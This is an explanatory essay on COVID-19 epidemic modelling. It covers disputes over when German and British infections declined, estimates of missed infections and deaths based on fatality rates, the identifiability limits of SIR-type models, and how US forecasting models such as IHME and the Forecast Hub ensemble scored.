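Both analyses of symptom dates found that infections had stopped rising about two weeks before the contact ban. Küchenhoff and colleagues point to the cancelled events, Chancellor Angela Merkel's appeal for distancing on 11 March, news coverage from Bergamo in Italy and the move to working from home. They don't claim to know how much each contributed.

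The three analyses agree more than the dispute suggests. All of them found that daily growth fell by another four or five percentage points between 24 and 27 March. At Wieland's rates, infections would have taken 53 days to halve before this change and 13 days after it. Wieland found no change that matched the school closures and concluded that the effectiveness of most German measures "remains questionable". That conclusion is too strong for the contact ban, since the decline became four times as steep one day after the ban took effect. The effect of school closures is also hard to detect when people are changing their behaviour for other reasons in the same week.

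The decline in actual infections in mid-March is less certain. Küchenhoff and colleagues cite an estimate that the share of infections detected in the main age groups halved between 2 March and 12 April. That would be a drop of about 1.5 percent a day in mid-March, enough to explain most of the 2 percent daily decline in detected infections. Wieland expected the opposite error, because testing rose 2.7-fold in one week in March and should have uncovered more infections. With either correction, growth of more than 20 percent a day had ended well before the contact ban.

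### The modellers' reply

Dehning, Spitzner and colleagues responded to their critics in September 2020 with *Model-based and model-free characterization of epidemic outbreaks*. They refitted their original model, this time to symptom dates. Three changes in transmission still described the data best. But the first change was now much larger, reducing growth from about 30 percent a day to about 4 percent, and growth was already close to zero after the second.

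They also argued that falling infections don't always mean an R below 1. In one of their simulations, R drops suddenly from 3 to 1.15. New infections fall for a while, although R stays above 1 throughout. The reason is that early in an epidemic, the number of new infections per day is β × I. When contacts fall, β falls at once, but the people who are already infectious remain so for days. The growth rate of new infections is therefore

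(β − γ) + (1/β)(dβ/dt)

The first term is positive whenever R is above 1. The second is negative while people are reducing their contacts, and it can outweigh the first.

This applies beyond the SIR model, though Küchenhoff and colleagues describe it as a peculiarity of that model. In any realistic model, new infections depend on both today's contacts and how many people are already infectious.

In Germany, new infections could have fallen for days while R was still above 1. With the original study's recovery rate of 0.13 per day, a β of 0.25 on 10 March gives an R of 1.9. If β then fell smoothly, new infections could have declined by 2 percent a day for 12 days before R reached 1 on 22 March. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the decline from 10 March doesn't prove that R was already below 1. The example also doesn't show that the contact ban was necessary, because R reaches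 1 the day before the ban.

The reply maintains that the main conclusions still hold, but its final wording is more cautious. It considers it "most plausible" that all the measures and the accompanying changes in behaviour reduced growth, and that growth fell substantially below zero close to the time of the contact ban. The symptom data are consistent with this but don't support the original claim that all three measures were needed to stop exponential growth.

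The modellers also tested whether their results would hold if Germany had missed most of its infections. Multiplying every case count by five or ten barely changed the results, as expected when the share of infections detected is constant. Treating a changing reporting delay as fixed was a more serious problem because it affected the main conclusion.

### How large was the effect?

A modeller who correctly dates a change in transmission can still get its size wrong. In *Characterizing the spread of CoViD-19*, Karlen (2020) considered an epidemic in which the transmission rate β falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a cut of 75 percent, and people become infectious an average of five days after infection. An analyst who assumes three days would estimate a cut of about 66 percent, and one who assumes seven days would estimate about 83 percent, even though both would have the correct growth rates before and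 after the change. Karlen therefore recommends comparing growth rates, which depend much less on these assumptions.

National figures can also combine epidemics that began to decline at different times. Küchenhoff and colleagues found that infections among Germans over 80 did not begin to fall until 25 March, about two weeks after the national total. Many of these infections came from outbreaks in care homes, which closing schools and shops could affect only indirectly. Because COVID-19 deaths are concentrated among the oldest people, an analyst who worked back from deaths would probably date the start of Germany's decline in infections too late, even with a perfect estimate of the delay.

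## Inferring infections from deaths: Britain in March 2020 and a study of 92 nations

Inferring infections from deaths requires a model that includes deaths, which the SEIR model doesn't. The omission hardly affects how the virus spreads in the model. With an infection fatality rate (IFR) of 1 percent and an R of 3, even if the people who die infected nobody, R would fall only to 2.97, and an uncontrolled epidemic would reach 93.8 percent of the population instead of 94.0 percent. Removing the dead from the population has a similarly small effect in the other direction. The survivors mix with just under 1 percent fewer people, so each contact is at most about 1 percent more likely to be with someone infectious.

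A model that leaves out deaths can't project the death toll or the public's reaction to it. Modellers also can't use such a model to estimate from the death count how many infections testing has missed. Britain badly needed that estimate in March 2020, when few people outside hospitals could get a test.

### The Oxford scenarios

On 24 March 2020, the day after Britain announced its lockdown, Lourenço, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Oxford released a draft paper that estimated past infections from deaths. They fitted an SIR model to the first 15 days of deaths in Britain (144 deaths up to 19 March) and Italy (197 deaths up to 6 March).

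In the model, the IFR is ρ × θ, where ρ is the share of the population vulnerable to severe disease and θ is the share of infected vulnerable people who die. Earlier studies of severely ill patients gave a reasonable value for θ, but nobody knew ρ, so the Oxford group tried values of ρ from 10 percent down to 0.1 percent. *Has over half of the UK already been exposed to COVID-19?*, McDonald's bulletin for a group of actuaries, set out what each value implied.

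The first two columns of the table give the Oxford scenarios for Britain. The other two are illustrations, which assume that θ is one in seven, R starts at 2.5 and nobody does anything to slow the epidemic. Under these assumptions, the epidemic infects 89 percent of 66 million people.

| Share of people vulnerable (ρ) | Share infected by 19 March | IFR | Deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
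| 10% | About 5% | 1.4% | 840,000 |
| 1% | Up to 40% | 0.14% | 84,000 |
| 0.1% | Up to 68% | 0.014% | 8,400 |

All three scenarios match the 144 deaths, although their final death tolls differ by a factor of 100. They can do so because deaths up to 19 March reflect infections up to about 2 March. If only one infected person in 7,000 dies, 144 deaths mean that about a million people, or 1.5 percent of the population, had caught the virus by 2 March. In the model, that share then rises to 68 percent in 17 days. By then, infections are already slowing because fewer people are left to infect, but the slowdown hasn't yet appeared in the deaths.

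The estimated share infected also depends on how fast infections grew in those 17 days. If 10 percent of people were vulnerable, 144 deaths imply only about 10,000 infections by 2 March. To reach 5 percent of the population by 19 March, infections would have had to multiply about 330-fold, doubling every two days. If they had doubled every three days instead, less than 1 percent of the population would have been infected. Simon Gubbins of the Pirbright Institute, in reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, warned that the model would overestimate the rate of spread because it treats each country as a single well-mixed population.

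### What was at stake

With 68 percent of people immune, an initial R of 2.5 would have fallen to 0.8, and the epidemic would have shrunk without any restrictions. With 5 percent immune, R would have been about 2.4, and lifting the lockdown would have restarted rapid growth. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that a very large number of hidden infections would make a second wave much less likely. He didn't think this would change Britain's immediate policy of reducing the pressure on hospitals.

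According to a Greater London Authority research briefing, early news coverage focused on the extreme possibility that more than half of Britons had caught the virus, while later reports urged caution. Paul Klenerman, a contributor to the Oxford research, objected in an AFP report carried by Medical Xpress (2020) that the model was meant only to look back at the start of the epidemic.

That defence is only partly convincing. The paper didn't claim that the 68 percent scenario was the most likely, and the University of Oxford's *New research stresses the urgent need for serologic testing* (2020) presents the need for antibody tests as the paper's main conclusion. But McDonald quotes a sentence from the paper saying that both countries had already built up "significant levels of herd immunity", which doesn't follow from the scenario with 5 percent infected.

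McDonald also thought the lowest values of ρ were implausible. Almost half of people over 65 in England had high blood pressure and nearly one in five had heart disease, so it seemed unlikely that only one Briton in a thousand was vulnerable. For Italy, the same scenario implied that 80 percent of the population had caught the virus by 6 March, yet 7,000 more Italians had died by the time McDonald wrote.

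Britain's deaths soon ruled out the scenario in which 0.1 percent of the population was vulnerable. In a population of 66 million, if one in seven vulnerable people died, the virus could kill at most about 9,400 people. Britain's hospital death count passed 10,000 on 12 April, less than three weeks after the paper appeared. The scenario with 1 percent vulnerable allowed up to ten times as many deaths, so deaths alone would not have ruled it out until the following winter.

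Antibody surveys, which the Oxford group had rightly said were needed, answered the question sooner. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre listed early results showing antibodies in 5 percent of people in Spain, 2 percent in Luxembourg and 10 percent in Geneva. In England, Imperial College's REACT-2 survey of about 100,000 adults found that 6 percent had antibodies by mid-July (13 percent in London). Some people's antibodies had probably faded by then, but not enough to hide infections in a third or more of the population. Since the 6 percent includes everyone infected after 19 March, even the Oxford scenario with the fewest infections probably had too many. The survey implied an IFR of 0.9 percent, the value Report 9 had assumed.

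### Why deaths alone can't settle it

The difficulty is one of identifiability. If h(s) is the share of fatal infections that end in death after s days, expected deaths on day t are

D(t) = IFR × Σ i(t − s) · h(s), summed over all delays s

where i(t − s) is the number of people infected s days earlier. Doubling infections on every day and halving the IFR leaves D(t) unchanged. Johndrow, Lum and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of SARS-CoV-2 infections and the impact of social distancing*, used an equation of this kind to estimate infections in four American states. Because deaths couldn't determine the IFR, they ran the analysis with three assumed values: 0.5, 1 and 1.5 percent. For the same deaths, the highest value implies about a third as many infections as the lowest.

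An SIR model adds some information because it ties the growth of infections to the number of people left to infect. But early on, infections grow as i₀e^(rt), where i₀ is the number on the first day, and deaths are a constant multiple of IFR × i₀ × e^(rt). The growth rate of deaths gives r, and their level gives the product IFR × i₀. Atkeson (2020) used an SIR model in *How Deadly Is COVID-19?* to show that many initial infections with a low fatality rate predict the same early deaths as few initial infections with a high one.

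A modeller can tell the two cases apart only when immunity slows the epidemic. The growth rate is βS/N − γ. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2 per day, growth starts at 0.3 per day. Once 1 percent of people have caught the virus, it falls to 0.295, a change that noisy daily counts would hide. At 20 percent it falls to 0.2, which a modeller could detect in deaths about three weeks later. But if people cut their contacts by a fifth, growth also falls to 0.2. A modeller who sees deaths slow can't tell from the curve whether immunity or reduced contact is the cause, which is why Atkeson found that effective restrictions make the fatality rate harder to estimate.

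Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They simulated epidemics with an SEIRD model, which adds deaths to SEIR, and then fitted the same model to the daily deaths. The data narrowed down the fatality rate sooner than the transmission and removal rates. This is possible because, in their simulations, the modeller knows the population size and the latent period, nobody changes their behaviour, and the virus spreads until immunity stops it, which no European country allowed in 2020. Under these conditions, the modeller can infer from the shape of the wave how many people caught the virus, and divide deaths by that number to get the IFR.

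The same study also shows that narrow error margins can be misleading. Across all the models they tested, Karami and colleagues classed 104 of 135 sets of parameter estimates as tightly constrained. In 27 of the 104, the range that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so less than 90 percent of the time, even though the fitted model had generated the data.

Karami and colleagues found that adding counts of infectious and recovered people to new cases greatly improved their estimates for an SEIR model. Piazzola, Tamellini and Tempone (2020), in *A note on tools for prediction under uncertainty and identifiability*, proved that perfect data on infectious, recovered and dead people determine every parameter of an SEIRD model with constant transmission. Britain, however, had usable figures only for deaths in March 2020.

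### Dating the decline without knowing the IFR

Not knowing the IFR matters little when dating a change in infections, because multiplying every day's infections by ten doesn't move the peak. Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, used deaths to estimate when fatal infections in Britain had begun to fall. To estimate the time from infection to death, Wood combined three studies of the time from symptoms to death, which covered 99 patients and gave averages of 17.8 to 20.2 days, and added the incubation period. Wood then looked for a smooth curve of infections that would have produced the observed deaths. The curve has to be smooth because many jagged curves would fit equally well.

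Wood found that fatal infections were already declining before the full lockdown began on 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, the decline started only a day or two later than in Britain. Hospital deaths in England peaked on 8 April, 15 days after the lockdown began, but people who died had on average caught the virus more than three weeks before their deaths, which also suggests that fatal infections peaked before the lockdown.

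An earlier Imperial College study by Flaxman and colleagues had credited lockdowns with a large effect, but its model allowed R to change only when governments announced new measures. When Wood let R change at any time, the same model also estimated that the decline began before the lockdown. As in the German dispute, the assumed dates of change affected the result.

Wood's result doesn't show that Britain could have managed without a lockdown. The German modellers showed that new infections can fall for a while with R still above 1. Most fatal infections are also in older people, who may have started avoiding others before everyone else did. The timing of the peak also doesn't show how quickly infections would have fallen under milder restrictions.

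### Errors that cancel in the case fatality rate

A country that reports both cases and deaths can divide deaths by cases to get a case fatality rate (CFR). By 18 May 2020 the world had recorded 317,000 deaths and 4.8 million cases, a CFR of 6.6 percent. *On Identifying and Mitigating Bias* (Angelopoulos, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) lists the reasons this ratio differs from the true risk of death. They include missed infections, the delay before death, and differences in how countries attribute deaths. Differences in attribution can raise or lower the ratio.

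Correcting only one of these errors can make an estimate worse. Suppose that the IFR is 1 percent, the country records one infection in five, cases double every six days and deaths occur two weeks after a positive test. Missed infections multiply the ratio of deaths to recorded cases by five and the delay divides it by five, so the ratio happens to equal the IFR. An analyst who corrects only for the delay gets 5 percent. If a lockdown then stops the growth in cases, the uncorrected ratio also climbs towards 5 percent over the following weeks, even though the disease is no deadlier.

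Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend testing infected people's contacts whether or not they have symptoms. A person's chance of being counted would then depend less on how ill they were. This is a use for contact tracing besides stopping transmission.

### Estimating how many cases each country missed

*Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* (Russell, Golding and colleagues, 2020) uses the bias in each country's case fatality ratio (CFR) to estimate what share of symptomatic cases the country detected. It assumes that 1.4 percent of people with symptoms die, and corrects each country's CFR for the delay between confirmation and death. If the corrected CFR is 14 percent, ten times the assumed risk, the country is probably finding only a tenth of its symptomatic cases.

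The table compares peak daily cases in the official figures with the peak in estimated symptomatic cases.

| Country | Confirmed cases at peak | Estimated symptomatic cases at peak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7,578 | 134,594 | 17.8 |
| Britain | 8,719 | 100,870 | 11.6 |
| Italy | 6,557 | 75,521 | 11.5 |
| Spain | 9,181 | 85,881 | 9.4 |
| United States | 48,529 | 280,631 | 5.8 |
| Peru | 24,603 | 24,603 | 1.0 |

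Ascertainment also fell substantially in many countries as the first wave peaked, so confirmed cases both rose and fell more slowly than infections. More testing didn't guarantee better detection. During two weeks in March, Britain carried out 80 tests for each new case, against a European average of 27, but found only an estimated 3 to 10 percent of people with symptoms.

This method still has the identifiability problem because it assumes a fatality rate to estimate infections. Russell and colleagues therefore compared their results with antibody surveys, and every survey except Denmark's fell within their 95 percent ranges. This agreement is useful support for the method, but the ranges were wide because the share of infected people without symptoms could be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent. For Belgium, they estimated that 5.6 to 24 percent of people had been infected by early June. The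 1.4 percent figure came from China, so applying it to every country also causes errors where the population is much older or younger than China's.

### When the deaths are missing too

Peru's ratio of 1.0, which would mean that the country found every symptomatic case at the height of its first wave, is more likely a result of missed deaths. The method assumes accurate death counts, and Russell and colleagues noted that deaths from all causes in Peru were well above normal. In 2021 Peru's government raised its official COVID-19 death toll 2.6-fold, from about 69,000 to about 180,000. If deaths were missed at the same rate in June 2020, the method would have overestimated ascertainment by the same factor, and the true figure would have been about 38 percent.

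Rich countries missed deaths as well. *Robustly estimating the COVID19 epidemic curve in northern Italy using all-cause mortality (2020)* compared certified COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, the number above what is normal for the time of year. In the worst-affected regions, certified deaths accounted for as little as half of the excess. Johndrow and colleagues mention that New York City raised its count by roughly 30 percent when it added people who had probably died of COVID-19 without a positive test. Unlike deaths that are reported late, these deaths are not added to the count simply by waiting longer.

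How undercounted deaths affect a model depends on where its IFR comes from. If certified deaths are half the true number and the modeller takes the IFR from a place with complete records, the estimate of infections will be half what it should be. If the modeller instead calculates the IFR by dividing the same incomplete deaths by infections estimated from a local antibody survey, the IFR will be too low by the same factor. The estimate of infections will then be right, but the model will still project too few deaths. A steady undercount doesn't change the estimated date of a peak, which is one reason Wood's question was easier to answer than Oxford's.

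### A model of 92 nations

Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman (2021), in *Behavioral Dynamics of COVID-19*, tried to estimate missed infections, missed deaths and people's reactions together. They built one compartmental model and fitted it to records up to 22 December 2020 from all 92 nations with reliable testing data. For each country, the model has to reproduce both reported cases and reported deaths, given the number of tests.

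The testing data help to separate the number of infections from their severity. In the model, the sickest people are tested first, so a country with few tests finds mainly severe cases and has a high case fatality rate (CFR). As testing expands to people with milder symptoms, the CFR falls. The size of that fall gives some indication of how many mild infections there were, which can't be inferred from deaths alone.

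Several feedback loops connect these parts. More infections cause more deaths, and people who see more deaths around them reduce their contacts, which slows the epidemic. Over time they tire of the precautions and respond less to the same risk, which Rahmandad and colleagues call adherence fatigue. The fatality rate rises when hospitals are crowded and falls as treatment improves. Rising infections also make tests scarcer, so the official figures can become less complete as the epidemic gets worse.

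Rahmandad and colleagues estimated that the 92 nations had 7.03 times as many infections as they reported and 1.44 times as many deaths. They put the overall IFR at 0.51 percent and found that it had fallen during the year. These figures are linked by a simple formula:

IFR = CFR × (true deaths / reported deaths) ÷ (true infections / reported cases)

Since 1.44 divided by 7.03 is about 0.2, the IFR is about a fifth of the CFR. Ignoring the missing deaths would have given an IFR of about 0.35 percent. The IFR of 0.51 percent is lower than England's 0.9 percent, as expected for a group that includes many countries with younger populations.

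The multiple of seven is an average over very different countries, so it shouldn't be used to correct any one country's figures. Russell and colleagues estimated that the share of symptomatic cases detected in March 2020 ranged from 2.4 percent in Bangladesh to nearly all in Chile, although missed deaths probably explain some of the highest estimates.

### How missed infections change a projection

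Missed infections can change whether a projection shows an epidemic growing or shrinking. Suppose a country has reported cases in 2 percent of its population, and current behaviour would give an R of 1.1 if nobody were immune. If the reported cases are all the infections, R is 1.08 and the epidemic grows. If the true number of infections is seven times higher, 14 percent of people are immune, R is 0.95 and the epidemic shrinks. Immunity makes little difference to the early growth of an epidemic with an R of 3, but it can stop the growth once people's caution is holding R close to 1.

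A modeller who mistakes reported cases for all infections will also use the CFR as if it were the IFR. In the 92 nations, this would project about five times too many deaths for a given number of future infections. *Identification and estimation of the SEIRD epidemic model for COVID-19* (2021) shows that estimating the initial R from reported cases, without allowing for unreported ones, can make the estimate too low even though the forecast can still exaggerate long-run deaths.

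The behavioural loop has a larger effect. Suppose, as a simplification, that people respond to daily deaths per million, d, so that

R = R₀ / (1 + kd)

where R₀ is the value without any caution and k measures how strongly people react. Deaths stop rising or falling when R is 1, which happens at d = (R₀ − 1)/k. With an R₀ of 3, a country with a k of 2 settles at one death per million a day, and a country with a k of 0.02 settles at 100. R is 1 in both. Rahmandad and colleagues found this pattern in their data: R fluctuated around 1 nearly everywhere, and differences in how strongly people responded to risk accounted for a hundredfold variation in deaths per head.

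Under-reported deaths weaken this loop. If people respond to the official count and the true number is 1.44 times as high, actual deaths settle 44 percent above the level they would reach with complete figures. Fatigue also raises deaths, by lowering k. In the full model, infections by December 2020 would have been 49 percent lower if people had kept responding to risk as they did at first. The model also projected that a modestly stronger response would prevent about 14 percent of cases and deaths in the period to June 2021, more than vaccinating half the population by then.

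These last results are less certain than the multiple of seven, because no survey measures fatigue the way antibody surveys measure past infection. A more contagious variant or colder weather can also make cases rise while deaths are high, and a model that doesn't fully account for them will overestimate fatigue. The estimate of unreported deaths may also be too low. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 2.7 times the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths reported. But that total covers a longer period and more countries, and it includes people who died because hospitals couldn't treat their other illnesses.

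### The case for a three-parameter model

The model of 92 nations needs a complex structure to reproduce deaths. In *COVID-19: The unreasonable effectiveness of simple models*, Carletti, Fanelli and Piazza (2020) found that a SIRD model with only three parameters reproduces the first wave of deaths very well. They used only data on deaths because they distrusted reported infections and recoveries, since testing changed so much during the wave.

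With a transmission rate β, a recovery rate γᵣ and a death rate γ_d, the equations of the SIRD model combine into one:

dD/dt = A(1 − e^(−βD/A)) − γD

Here D is the number of deaths so far, γ is γᵣ + γ_d, and A is γ_d × S₀, where S₀ is the number of people susceptible at the start. Carletti and colleagues plotted daily deaths against total deaths for a range of countries. The curve followed the data closely in all of them, in both mild and severe outbreaks.

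This is good evidence that a model doesn't need compartments for testing, hospitals or behaviour if it is only meant to describe one wave of deaths. The method also helped expose problems in other data. In Italy, reported active infections peaked nearly a month after daily deaths. Carletti and colleagues attributed the gap to a rapid expansion of testing, while Ma and colleagues attributed similar gaps to reporting delays. Both causes probably contributed.

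The fit can't determine how many people caught the virus, because the death rate γ_d and the number of susceptible people S₀ enter the equation only through their product, A. A large susceptible population with a low death rate therefore gives the same curve as a small one with a high death rate, as in the Oxford scenarios. To estimate infections, Carletti and colleagues had to assume a fatality rate, and they chose 1.2 percent. This implied that Italy and Germany had each reported about 15 percent of infections. With a rate of 0.6 percent, the same calculation would have given about 7.5 percent.

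The fit also doesn't show when infections peaked. In the SIRD model, daily deaths are a fixed share of the people currently infected, so Carletti and colleagues took the peak in deaths as the true peak of the epidemic. But people typically died about three weeks after infection, so new infections must have peaked well before deaths did.

The most serious limitation is that β is constant, so only immunity can end the wave in the model. Carletti and colleagues showed that a cut in transmission during the wave produces a curve of the same form with a lower R, so the curve can fit well whether immunity or a lockdown ended the wave. Italy had recorded about 35,000 deaths by the end of June 2020. At a fatality rate of 1.2 percent, that implies about 2.9 million infections, or 5 percent of the population. On the fitted curve, the epidemic was nearly over by then, although about 57 million Italians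 had never had the virus. More people died of COVID-19 in Italy between October and December than in the first nine months of the year.

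## How US forecasts scored, 2020 to 2026

Carletti and colleagues fitted their three-parameter model to waves of deaths that had already happened. Forecasting a wave is a harder test, and since 2020 American teams have published millions of forecasts that anyone can compare with the outcome. If leaving out case-finding, reporting delays or deaths makes forecasts much worse, the models that include them should have been more accurate.

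### IHME's curve without transmission

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, released its first COVID-19 forecasts in late March 2020, and White House officials soon cited them. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains why IHME avoided the SEIR model. Most SEIR models at the time projected that nearly everyone would catch the virus unless governments acted, and did not account for people changing their behaviour. IHME instead fitted a curve directly to reported deaths, without modelling infections or transmission.

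IHME's curve for daily deaths was bell-shaped, so its forecasts had deaths falling as quickly as they had risen. In March and April, daily deaths in the US took about three weeks to climb from 200 to 2,000. On a symmetrical curve they would have been back at 200 by early May, when the true number was still above 1,500. On 8 April IHME forecast about 60,000 deaths by early August. The country passed that total before the end of April, and IHME's later paper, *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, reports 199,213 deaths by 21 September.

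The forecasts' uncertainty ranges were also too narrow. Marchant, Cripps, Tanner and colleagues checked them in April 2020 and found that a state's deaths the next day fell outside IHME's 95 percent range up to 70 percent of the time. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) describes one cause. IHME fitted cumulative deaths as if each day's error were independent of the last, but each day's total includes the previous day's, so the data held less information than IHME assumed.

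These errors came from leaving out transmission, since the model described only deaths. A bell curve cannot show deaths falling slowly for months, as they do when R settles just below 1, or rising again, as they can when people go back to work.

IHME replaced the model in stages. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, an evaluation by IHME's own staff, gives 4 May as the date of the switch to a hybrid of curve-fitting and SEIR. That day the forecast of deaths by early August rose to about 134,000, more than double its April low. A third version, introduced at the end of May, estimated infections from deaths, fed them into an SEIR model, and adjusted transmission for testing, restrictions, mask use and season.

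In the published version of that evaluation, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared the third model with six others that covered several countries. For forecasts made in October 2020, the typical error in total deaths twelve weeks later was 24.6 percent for IHME and 23.7 percent for SIKJalpha, a model from the University of Southern California. A model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had the largest error, 36.4 percent. These percentages understate the errors in forecasting new deaths, because total deaths include everyone who died before the forecast. If 200,000 people have died and 40,000 more die in the next six weeks, a forecast of 60,000 more deaths is 50 percent too high, but the forecast total is only 8 percent too high.

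The MIT model and one from the University of California, Los Angeles, explicitly allowed for undetected cases, and both underestimated deaths by 9 or 10 percent at six weeks. A model from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which multiplied forecast cases by a constant fatality rate, had nearly the same error. Seven models are too few to isolate the effect of one feature, but allowing for undetected cases didn't guarantee a good forecast.

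### Georgia's 23,000 deaths

Georgia began reopening businesses on 24 April 2020. According to Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, a Massachusetts General Hospital model projected more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the reopening, but the state recorded 896.

The projection was conditional on restrictions ending, and the obvious explanation for its error is that many Georgians stayed at home anyway. But the dates suggest something else was wrong too. If death comes three weeks after infection, everyone who died within 30 days of the reopening had caught the virus by day 9.

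Suppose that without the reopening, deaths would have continued at 30 a day, close to the actual average, and that infections doubled every four days once it began. People infected before the reopening would account for about 630 deaths in that month, and people infected in the next nine days for about 650. The total would be nearly 1,300 deaths, assuming people took almost no precautions. If people instead died as soon as they caught the virus, the same growth would produce about 31,000 deaths, or somewhat fewer once immunity slowed the spread.

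The projection therefore probably either placed deaths much too soon after infection or started with far too many hidden infections. The two totals are not enough to tell which. The model was compartmental and included deaths, so the delay before death may have mattered more in this case than whether the model had a compartment for the dead.

### Overforecasting in Texas

The University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium forecast hospital patients, intensive-care patients and deaths in the Austin area, and its work influenced the city's staged restrictions. Sudhakar and colleagues compared forecasts from 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022 with outcomes up to 20 days later. The model tended to forecast too many hospital and intensive-care patients, especially further ahead and during surges. In one comparison, the upward error in its hospital forecasts was 126 patients larger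 when numbers were rising than when they were falling. The bias was weaker for deaths.

Sudhakar and colleagues blame the SIR framework, citing its assumption that people mix at random, its closed population and its crude treatment of the latent period. They didn't test any of these explanations by changing the model, or compare it with a simpler forecast. Their description of the model also makes the diagnosis difficult. They say the consortium used mobile-phone data, age groups and risk groups, and they alternate between calling the model a curve-fitting method and a compartmental one.

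A simpler explanation would apply to almost any model that assumes current growth will continue. Suppose 300 patients are in hospital and the number is growing by 4 percent a day. Such a model would forecast 657 patients after 20 days. If growth instead slows gradually to zero over that time, there will be about 446, so the forecast is 211 too high. If patient numbers are falling by 4 percent a day and the decline slows in the same way, the forecast is too low by only about 67. Averaged over surges and declines, the forecasts are too high, and the errors are largest in surges.

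The forecasts may also have been wrong partly because people acted on them. If a city tightens restrictions because a model projects full hospitals, fewer patients arrive than projected. Sudhakar and colleagues stress how much the forecasts affected policy but don't adjust for this effect. They evaluated one model in one city, which is far too little to support their claim that the conclusions apply to every model built from differential equations.

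### How the Forecast Hub keeps score

In spring 2020 Nicholas Reich's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and CDC set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted forecasts every week in the same format, and the hub published them before anyone knew the outcome, so modellers could not later leave out the ones that turned out wrong.

The hub's main measure is the weighted interval score, which rewards forecasters for being close and for being honest about uncertainty. A forecast consists of a median m and several ranges. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

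IS = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

The full score combines K such ranges with the error of the median, where y is the outcome:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better. Suppose two teams both forecast 100 hospital admissions. One gives an 80 percent range of 70 to 140, and the other gives 95 to 105. If 102 people are admitted, the cautious team scores 5.3 and the confident one 1.3. If 150 are admitted, the cautious team scores 28 and the confident one 47. A team that always gives narrow ranges will score badly as soon as the epidemic changes direction.

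Forecast errors are larger when there are more patients, so a score is hard to interpret on its own. Evaluators usually divide a team's score by the score of a baseline that repeats the latest figure, or by the score of the hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

In 2022, Cramer and colleagues found that the hub's ensemble was more consistently accurate at forecasting deaths than any single model. Errors were three to five times larger 20 weeks ahead than one week ahead. Lopez and colleagues later examined 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. Most teams beat the baseline, but during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when officials most needed the forecasts, the 95 percent ranges contained the true number less than half the time. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021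 but kept publishing death forecasts until 2023.

Much of this difference comes from the delays. On the timeline used earlier, a case appears in the figures about 11 days after infection and a death occurs after about 22. Deaths two weeks from now will therefore be mostly among people who caught the virus about eight days ago, many of whom are about to appear in the case figures. Cases two weeks from now will come from infections three days from now, so a forecaster has to predict transmission that hasn't happened yet. In this respect, forecasting deaths four weeks ahead is about as hard as forecasting cases 17 days ahead.

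Deaths are easier to forecast because they lag infections, though the same delay makes them a poor guide to current infections. An accurate death forecast is also less impressive, because much of the information is already in the case counts. Forecasting deaths from case counts works only while the ratio of deaths to cases is fairly stable.

The CDC now asks for forecasts of hospital admissions, partly because deaths have become too rare in many places and partly because hospitals can respond by adding staff or postponing operations. Admissions occur only about ten days after infection, so forecasters get much less advance warning of them than of deaths.

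### What the best long-range models had in common

In *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) examined which kinds of model had forecast deaths best. They classified 61 models from the hub and analysed 463,305 forecasts that 58 of them made between April 2020 and March 2021, up to 20 weeks ahead. The benchmark was a forecast that weekly deaths would stay the same.

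The table converts their statistical results into typical errors relative to that benchmark.

| Type of model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | 8 weeks ahead | 14 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmental, reset to recent data | 6% larger | 16% smaller | 22% smaller | 14% smaller |
| Compartmental, not reset | 25% larger | About the same | About the same | 8% larger |
| No transmission (statistical or machine learning) | 15% larger | About the same | About the same | 16% larger |
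| Combinations of several models | 13% larger | 4% smaller | – | – |

The models in the first row use state-resetting, which means correcting the number of people in each compartment before forecasting. Suppose a state records 10 deaths a day, the IFR is 0.5 percent and people are infectious for ten days. About 2,000 people then leave the infectious group each day, so the group contains about 20,000 people. If the simulation has drifted to 12,000, the modeller replaces that number with 20,000 and starts the forecast from there. This correction uses a simple observation model in reverse, estimating the number of infectious people from deaths, so it requires death data and an IFR.

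The comparison is descriptive. Teams that reset their models may also have been more skilled in other ways, and the differences between model types were small compared with those between individual models. Even so, in forecasts less than about five weeks ahead, compartmental models without this correction were no better on average than methods that don't model transmission. Their advantage in longer forecasts was modest and irregular.

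The three most accurate models for long-range forecasts came from IHME, the independent data scientist Youyang Gu, and a modeller listed as BPagano. Most teams estimated the latest R and assumed it would never change. Gu instead let R change in stages, from its initial value to one under restrictions, then another after reopening, and eventually to about 1. IHME assumed a state would restore restrictions if daily deaths passed 8 per million. BPagano estimated infections by shifting deaths back in time and dividing by the IFR.

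Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan then tested whether a very simple model with similar features could compete. They used SEIRb, the SEIR model with a behavioural response that Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan later used for their simulated city. In this version, people react to deaths after a lag, and the model includes weather and state-resetting. It has no testing, reporting delays, hospitals, age groups or variants. It ranked near the top at longer horizons, but IHME's much more detailed model did better.

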